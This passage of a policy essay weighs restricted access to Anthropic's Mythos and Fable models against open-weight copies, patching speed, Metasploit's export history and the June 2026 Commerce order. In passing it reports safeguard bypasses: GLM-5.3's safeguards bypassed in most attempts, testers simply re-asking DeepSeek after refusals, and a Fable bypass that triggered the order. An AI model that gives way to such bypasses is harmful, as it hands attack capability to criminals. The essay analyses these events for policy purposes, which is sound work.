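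The true share of flaws fixed is probably higher. In one month, Mozilla alone fixed almost twice as many bugs as the whole ledger lists as fixed, so the ledger evidently omits many bugs that partners found and fixed in their own products. Maintainers may also fix flaws without telling Anthropic. But even if the real number of fixes were ten times as high, more than half of the flaws in the ledger would still be open. Mythos can find flaws much faster than maintainers can deal with them.

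Attackers ignore most flaws. More than 100,000 were added to public records in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, but VulnCheck found that the share attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4% (Clubic, *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, 2026). A backlog of thousands is therefore less alarming than its size suggests, provided maintainers first deal with the flaws attackers are likely to exploit. But because the total has doubled, a steady share still means about twice as many exploited flaws, or roughly 1,400 this year.

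It is harder to tell how many attacks the delay prevented. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. When he made this argument, GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, and he saw little public evidence of extra harm. He expected attacks to become more frequent, without a sudden change in risk.

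Later that month, researchers disclosed so many critical flaws, including some in the programming platform GitLab, that people called the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word. He saw the strain on emergency response teams as a sign that the system was working, because more people were trying to fix the problem.

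Lambert's argument has a gap because defenders had nearly five months with Mythos before GLM-5.3 arrived, while an accidental release in April would have given them no time. The quiet September could mean that Mythos-class models are less dangerous than people feared, or that Glasswing's partners had already repaired the most exposed software. Public evidence isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

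Attackers may also have had little reason to change their methods yet. By mid-September, Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, had seen no increase in attacks on previously unknown flaws. He thought opportunistic criminals were still doing well enough with years-old flaws. If he is right, a head start in finding new flaws matters most against governments and the best-organised gangs, at least until AI can carry out a whole attack cheaply.

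### Putting a number on the head start

A simple formula shows how the delay and the speed of patching work together. Let *L* be the time before copies of the capability reach attackers, and *h* the half-life of patching, which is how long owners take to patch half of the affected machines. If they keep patching at the same rate, half the machines are still unpatched after one half-life, a quarter after two and an eighth after three. The share patched before the copies arrive is

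1 − 2^(−*L*/*h*)

The following results are illustrative. They use delays of 6.5 months, the middle of Barry's range, and three months, which Raschka found on general tests. They also use a four-month half-life for open flaws, which roughly matches a company fixing 15.5% of them each month, the typical rate that Jacobs and colleagues cited.

| Patching half-life | Copies arrive after 3 months | Copies arrive after 6.5 months |
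|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 78% |
| About 4 months | 40% | 67% |
| 12 months | 16% | 31% |

If the half-life of unpatched systems is 12 months, lengthening the delay from 3 months to 6.5 raises the share patched by 15 percentage points. Keeping the delay at 3 months but cutting the half-life to 3 months raises it by 34 points. A government might therefore do more good by paying to help hospitals install updates than by trying to delay Chinese developers by another few months.

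Real half-lives vary far more than those in the table. The Cyentia Institute found half-lives of about 22 days for Google and Microsoft products and 900 days for Linux and SAP software. With a delay of 6.5 months, the formula implies that owners would patch more than 99% of machines in the faster group and 14% in the slower one. A head start helps most when patching speed falls between these extremes. A company whose machines update themselves within weeks needs little more than the time its suppliers take to write the patches, and a factory that avoids touching its systems for years gains little from the delay. Z.ai's two-week delay would have allowed owners to patch only about a tenth of their machines, even with a half-life of three months.

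The formula is optimistic because it assumes a patch is already available when the head start begins. But someone first has to find the flaw, report it and wait for a repair. Anthropic allows software makers up to 135 days for this. If a maker takes all 135 days, only about two months of a 6.5-month head start remain for installing the patch. With a half-life of three months, the share patched then falls from 78% to less than 40%.

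It also treats all machines as equal, although an intruder may need only one, and assumes that attackers learn nothing until the copies arrive. Ament and colleagues' experiment with Firefox shows why the second assumption matters, since each published fix gives attackers a clue to the flaw. Once a capable model is available, every owner who waits to install a patch is exposed to anyone willing to spend about $1,000 on an exploit. Owners also don't patch at a constant rate. They usually patch the easy machines first and leave some unpatched forever.

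Finally, the formula covers only flaws that defenders found before the copies arrived. Programmers keep introducing new flaws, and a later model may find old ones that Mythos Preview missed. This could make restricted access more valuable. If defenders always have a model several months ahead of the attackers', they can check new software before releasing it and fix flaws before users would need to install a patch. This works only for developers who are in the programme and have time to act on the results.

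### Copied convenience and copied danger

Metasploit's history offers little guidance on the copying of restricted AI capabilities. When Raphael Mudge released Armitage, a free graphical interface for Metasploit, users got some of the convenience that Pro's customers paid for, but they already had the exploits from the free edition. A copy of a restricted model, by contrast, gives people the hazardous capability itself.

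The copy is also likely to have weaker safeguards. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison because it sells Claude, but AISI had a similar experience with earlier open models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, the testers asked again.

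Copies can also be much cheaper to run. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was considerably weaker, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus.

Defenders also benefit from the copies, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. A hospital that could not get into Glasswing can download GLM-5.3 and search its own software for vulnerabilities. Once that open model is available, refusing the same help to legitimate users of a hosted model protects fewer people, because determined attackers can use the open one instead. The restriction still has some value while the open model is harder to use or less reliable, but it keeps slowing defenders after most of its benefit has gone.

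An AI developer can't be as relaxed about copies of its restricted model as Rapid7 was about Armitage. Copies may appear within only a few months, and a hospital that spends weeks waiting for approval has that much less time to use the model before they do.

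## Who qualifies for access, and what export law adds

Rapid7 also makes some people wait for Metasploit because of American export law. It announced in *Availability of Metasploit Community & Metasploit Pro Trials Outside US & Canada* that, from 19 April 2015, anyone outside the US and Canada who wanted Pro or the free Community edition would have to request a licence and give details of themselves or their organisation. Rapid7's review could take up to 48 hours. The company approved most private users and turned away foreign government agencies unless the US Commerce Department had authorised them.

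The check did not apply to the Framework, so a foreign spy agency that couldn't get Pro could still download the same exploits. Rapid7 mainly checked whether applicants worked for a government and did not screen for criminals, so a criminal posing as a private consultant would probably have passed.

### The encryption rule and the Wassenaar dispute

The Commerce Department controls exports of dual-use goods through its Export Administration Regulations, which cover Metasploit because the software uses encryption. An exception in section 740.17 lets companies send encryption products to most countries without a separate licence. Rapid7's *Notice of U.S. Export Controls for Restricted Products* places Pro and Community in a stricter class, which requires a licence for government users outside the United States and Canada, so Rapid7 still checks foreign requests for Pro trials.

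In May 2015 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed controlling such products for their ability to break into systems as well. The bureau was carrying out a commitment under the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement among 41 countries to coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods. The proposal covered products that create, operate or deliver "intrusion software", and Rapid7's *Wassenaar Arrangement* explains that these included the commercial editions of Metasploit.

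Rapid7 would have needed a licence to export those editions anywhere except Canada. The bureau said it would normally refuse licences for products that supported rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence, or zero-day exploits, which use flaws the software's maker doesn't know about. It would also have ended several licence exceptions, so testers would have needed a licence to carry Pro abroad on a laptop, and American companies would have needed one to send it to their own foreign offices.

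The open-source Framework was exempt again. Dave Aitel, whose company Immunity sold penetration-testing software, complained in *Why you should fear the new regulations more than you think* (Aitel, 2015) that the department favoured free tools but treated the same kind of tool, when sold, as "banned like plutonium". He pointed out that the payment-card industry and many government rules required penetration tests. He also thought the line between ordinary and zero-day exploits had no technical meaning, because a modular toolkit that can run one kind can run the other.

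Aitel had a commercial interest, but Metasploit's editions support his first point, since the free one had all the exploits. He later warned in *More Wassenaar, Sorry* (Aitel, 2015) that even the exemption was weak, because it protected only the finished, public product. He argued that if an American and a foreign colleague wrote a module together and then decided not to publish it, they could be criminally liable.

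The bureau never adopted the proposal in that form. The dispute is still relevant to AI because it shows export officials regulating a tool based on whether its maker had published it, even when the published and unpublished versions were equally dangerous.

### The June 2026 order

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The government was concerned that people could bypass Fable's safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks.

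Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. Better software would not have solved this quickly. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that people do not state their nationality when they register for an account and can easily disguise their location.

The order covered both the general and restricted tiers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes it as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Because Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, doubts about Fable's safeguards made it unclear who could reach Mythos's abilities. Anthropic had decided that Fable was safe for the public, but that decision did not bind the government.

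#### The legal basis

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the department uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the department has used such notices fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but none had been as broad as this one.

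Lutnick cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department require a licence when a product might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the second power covers only specified countries, whereas the order applied to foreigners from anywhere.

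It is also doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export. Under the regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"). But a Fable user receives answers to prompts, not the weights or source code. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had said that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau did not already have that power.

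The department could argue that distillation makes access equivalent to handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review counters that the regulations do not treat giving a foreign national an ordinary compiled program as a deemed export, even though someone can work backwards from it to something like its source code. This is a good legal answer, but the department's argument is stronger as policy, since Anthropic has accused rivals of distilling Claude through millions of exchanges.

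A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless set out the government's case in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. If officials believed a bypass could give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical arguments later. That reasoning could justify a pause of a few days, but it does not explain why the order had to cover every country.

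#### What Anthropic agreed to

On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. About 100 American organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

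The less restricted model therefore came back five days before the safeguarded one. The order is understandable because Anthropic could give the government the names of Mythos's users, which it could not do for the public. Vetting helped the approved American organisations, but Anthropic was still discussing access for Glasswing's foreign partners with the government when the controls ended.

According to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Lutnick wrote in his letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks and to report malicious activity. The company would also work with the government on rules for these models and future ones. Lutnick kept the option of restoring the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

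According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), government testers would get early access to major new models and their safeguards. The company would tell officials about serious bypasses, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary industry standard. Anthropic had also trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but flagged more harmless programming requests.

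Anthropic said the original problem was minor. In its tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion. But it also said the department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested Fable's old and new safeguards and considered them extremely strong. If so, the department had experts who could have judged the bypass before suspending the model.

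By contrast, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 that month to a small group of partners and shared their names with the government, at officials' request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". A June executive order had set up a voluntary system that let developers give the government up to 30 days with a new model before trusted partners received it.

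### Published code and published weights

The export regulations generally don't cover published software (section 734.7). If the software contains encryption code, its maker may first have to tell the government where the code is. Anyone can then download it, which is why neither the 2015 check nor the Wassenaar proposal affected the Framework.

In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created an export classification, 4E091, for the weights of some advanced AI models. The classification did not cover open-weight models, because nobody can contain a file once it has been published worldwide, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It formally removed the classification on 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues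 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports.

The table shows how the regulations applied to software and models after that change.

| What the user gets | Example | Export treatment in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published code | Metasploit Framework | Exempt |
| A paid copy of a program | Metasploit Pro | Licence needed for government users outside the US and Canada |
| Published weights | gpt-oss-120b | No classification for weights, and no practical way to recall copies |
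| Use of a hosted model | Mythos 5.2 | Not traditionally an export, but the department required licences for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June |

The November rule restricts remote computing by controlling the export of chips. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Chips have to be shipped, so officials have a physical product to follow, which they don't have with a hosted model. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only if officials apply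 them at the right points.

#### When only the hosted model is controlled

In June, the government's order took Fable away from a hospital in Germany but left Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model, available to anyone. Anthropic found that Kimi, among other models, could reproduce the results in the Amazon report. The order therefore took a useful tool from defenders without keeping that ability from attackers. It may have kept other abilities from them, since Fable was the stronger model and someone might have found a more serious bypass.

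The balance is worse now that anyone can download GLM-5.3, whose abilities Anthropic's researchers compared with those of Mythos Preview. If the department repeated the order against Mythos 5.2, approved foreign defenders would have to fall back on a model that attackers already had. The only attackers to lose access would be those who had bypassed the vetting or Fable's safeguards. American export law would not prevent another Chinese release, because it governs what leaves the United States.

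The different treatment also gives developers a poor incentive to publish their weights. A company that hosts its model can watch for misuse and close accounts, but the government may order it to stop serving foreigners. Publishing the weights avoids much of that risk but gives up those controls. Aitel's complaint about Metasploit is stronger here, because the free Framework was already as dangerous as Pro in most respects, whereas publishing a frontier model's weights would remove real protections.

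The department could try to stop an American developer from publishing a model, since the exemption for published material doesn't cover a model that is still unpublished. That would raise a constitutional question. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026), Vagle considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway.

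### Who may join a restricted tier

Export law limits whom an American developer can serve, and the developer chooses its customers within those limits. The most detailed published rules are those for Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program.

| Applicant | Anthropic's position in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Individual | Defense Access only, on a paid plan |
| Small firm | Can apply for any tier, but must prove its identity and meet the security requirements |
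| Foreign organisation | Can apply; Anthropic considers local law and whether someone could divert the access or force the organisation to hand it over |
| Organisation that mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers | Can apply, but Anthropic is more cautious |

Access depends mainly on the kind of work an organisation does. Anthropic built the programme for defence, and a company whose main business is something else may not qualify.

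These rules are hard on people who work alone. A freelance penetration tester in Brazil, for example, can download the Metasploit Framework and use it on a client's network the same day. To try Pro, she would have to show that she did not work for a restricted government agency. With Anthropic she could get only Defense Access, which doesn't include penetration testing. She could not use it on her clients' systems either, because only an administrator of an approved organisation can apply to offer that service. Registering a company might solve the problem, but she would then need to meet the requirements for organisations, and a criminal could register a company too.

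OpenAI has been more open to individuals, and Google gives priority to governments, whereas Rapid7 had to screen out foreign ones. Anthropic offers Mythos to verified American public-sector security teams, but it is cautious about military and police customers, both American and foreign, because it considers them more likely to pass the capabilities on or use them for something else. A police force, for example, might use the same model to protect its own network and to break into a suspect's phone.

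#### The government's review

The US government helps review new applicants for Specialized Access, Anthropic's highest tier. Anthropic is also working with the government to make more organisations eligible, in the United States and abroad.

The department's role is now narrower and more orderly than it was in June, since officials review one applicant at a time and the public model stays available. This may also make another sudden suspension less likely. But a foreign company that wants the highest tier now needs the support of another country's government, and Anthropic's guide to the programme does not explain what officials look for or how a rejected applicant could appeal.

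### Complaints about fairness

The June order added nationality to a complaint that had been about large firms. Sobhan reported that some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch". The European Commission warned that the controls should not discriminate, and more than 80 security executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift them, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. A hospital in Lyon needs to find its own security flaws as much as one in Boston does, but French voters have no say in choosing the US officials who decide whether it may use the best tool.

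Political favouritism is a related worry. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in February after the company refused to supply a model without limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Just Security noted that this led some people to wonder whether the government had singled Anthropic out. The quick settlement and the similar request to OpenAI are some evidence against this, but outsiders had little chance to judge because the letter was private and gave Anthropic no details of the concern.

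Leaving the choice to companies is not clearly fairer. Reddie argues that controls on use turn companies into gatekeepers, and that their commercial interests may differ from the public's. A developer might prefer a large customer to a small one, or refuse access to a competitor.

Anthropic replies that cybersecurity is dual-use, so it cannot give everyone the access that defenders need. It says it wants the programme to reach as many defenders as it responsibly can, but it must be able to confirm who they are. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, provided they follow a transparent and fair process set out in law.

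The reply justifies having some restrictions, since giving everyone access would make the restricted tier useless, and a developer can hardly give its most dangerous tools to someone it cannot identify. It is less convincing about how the company makes decisions. Anthropic asked the government for a clear legal process, and its own rejected applicants could reasonably ask Anthropic for written reasons and an independent appeal. The Center for American Progress wants similar protections when a government restricts a model, including mandatory disclosure and access to the courts, but these would not help someone a private company had turned down.

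### Tiers run by regulators

One proposal would take the decision away from developers. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would have public bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, assign AI systems to three tiers:

- **AI for Learning** has deliberately limited abilities. Anyone may use it anonymously, and developers may publish the weights.
- **AI for Exploration** is for research and business. Users register and identify themselves, and the checks become stricter as the systems become more capable.
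- **Full-Scale Frontier AI** is for vetted organisations, which use it through a controlled service that records what they do. Developers may not publish the weights.

A regulator would judge each system on its capability (*C*), its autonomy (*A*), the possible consequences in its field (*D*), and its declared use and safety record (*S*). Each factor points to a tier from 1 to 3, and the system goes into the highest:

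*T* = max{*T*<sub>C</sub>, *T*<sub>A</sub>, *T*<sub>D</sub>, *T*<sub>S</sub>}

A tutoring program for schools that is built on a model with frontier hacking skills belongs in tier 3 because of its capability, even though its declared use would place it in tier 1. A company cannot lower a system's tier by describing it as educational. An agent that can act for long periods without supervision may also move up a tier, even if its other abilities are modest.

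Rapid7's Framework and Pro have the same exploits, so under this system a regulator that looked at their capabilities would probably put them in the same tier, whatever their price.

Fable would be harder to place. It uses the same weights as Mythos, which suggests tier 3, and that would end public access. But its safeguards block most dangerous requests, so a regulator that tested the whole service might put it in tier 2. Toh and Jain would draw this line mainly with tests of dangerous capabilities, but testing the model and testing the service could give opposite results. In June, Anthropic defended the safeguarded service while the government worried about the model behind it. A regulator would have to decide which of the two to judge before its tiers could be of much use.

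Toh and Jain have a good answer to the problem of developers judging themselves. They prefer to have an independent body assign tiers by certifying each system against published criteria. Developers could assign tiers quickly, but without an independent check. Fixed legal thresholds would carry more authority, but they are slow and crude. Toh and Jain also want an international body to set common standards, as engineers already do for the internet. With published criteria, Anthropic would at least have known before it launched Fable what its safeguards had to achieve.

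A regulator might not be neutral, though. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation belongs to the same department that suspended Fable, so an expert body needs some independence from the officials above it. *Fable's Return and Fallout* raises the separate danger that companies might influence the regulator until it approved only a few models. Toh and Jain accept that their system would still concentrate powerful AI in fewer hands. They also expect weights to leak and developers in some countries to publish regardless, so they claim only that it would make the spread of frontier models rarer and more expensive.

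They also give much more detail on classifying systems than on recognising trustworthy users. The criteria for the top tier would be an organisation's need, its responsibility and safeguards, and the harm that misuse could cause. These are sensible, but Anthropic already uses similar ones. The freelance tester in Brazil could complain to a public body, which is an improvement, but that body would still have to decide whether she was really a tester.
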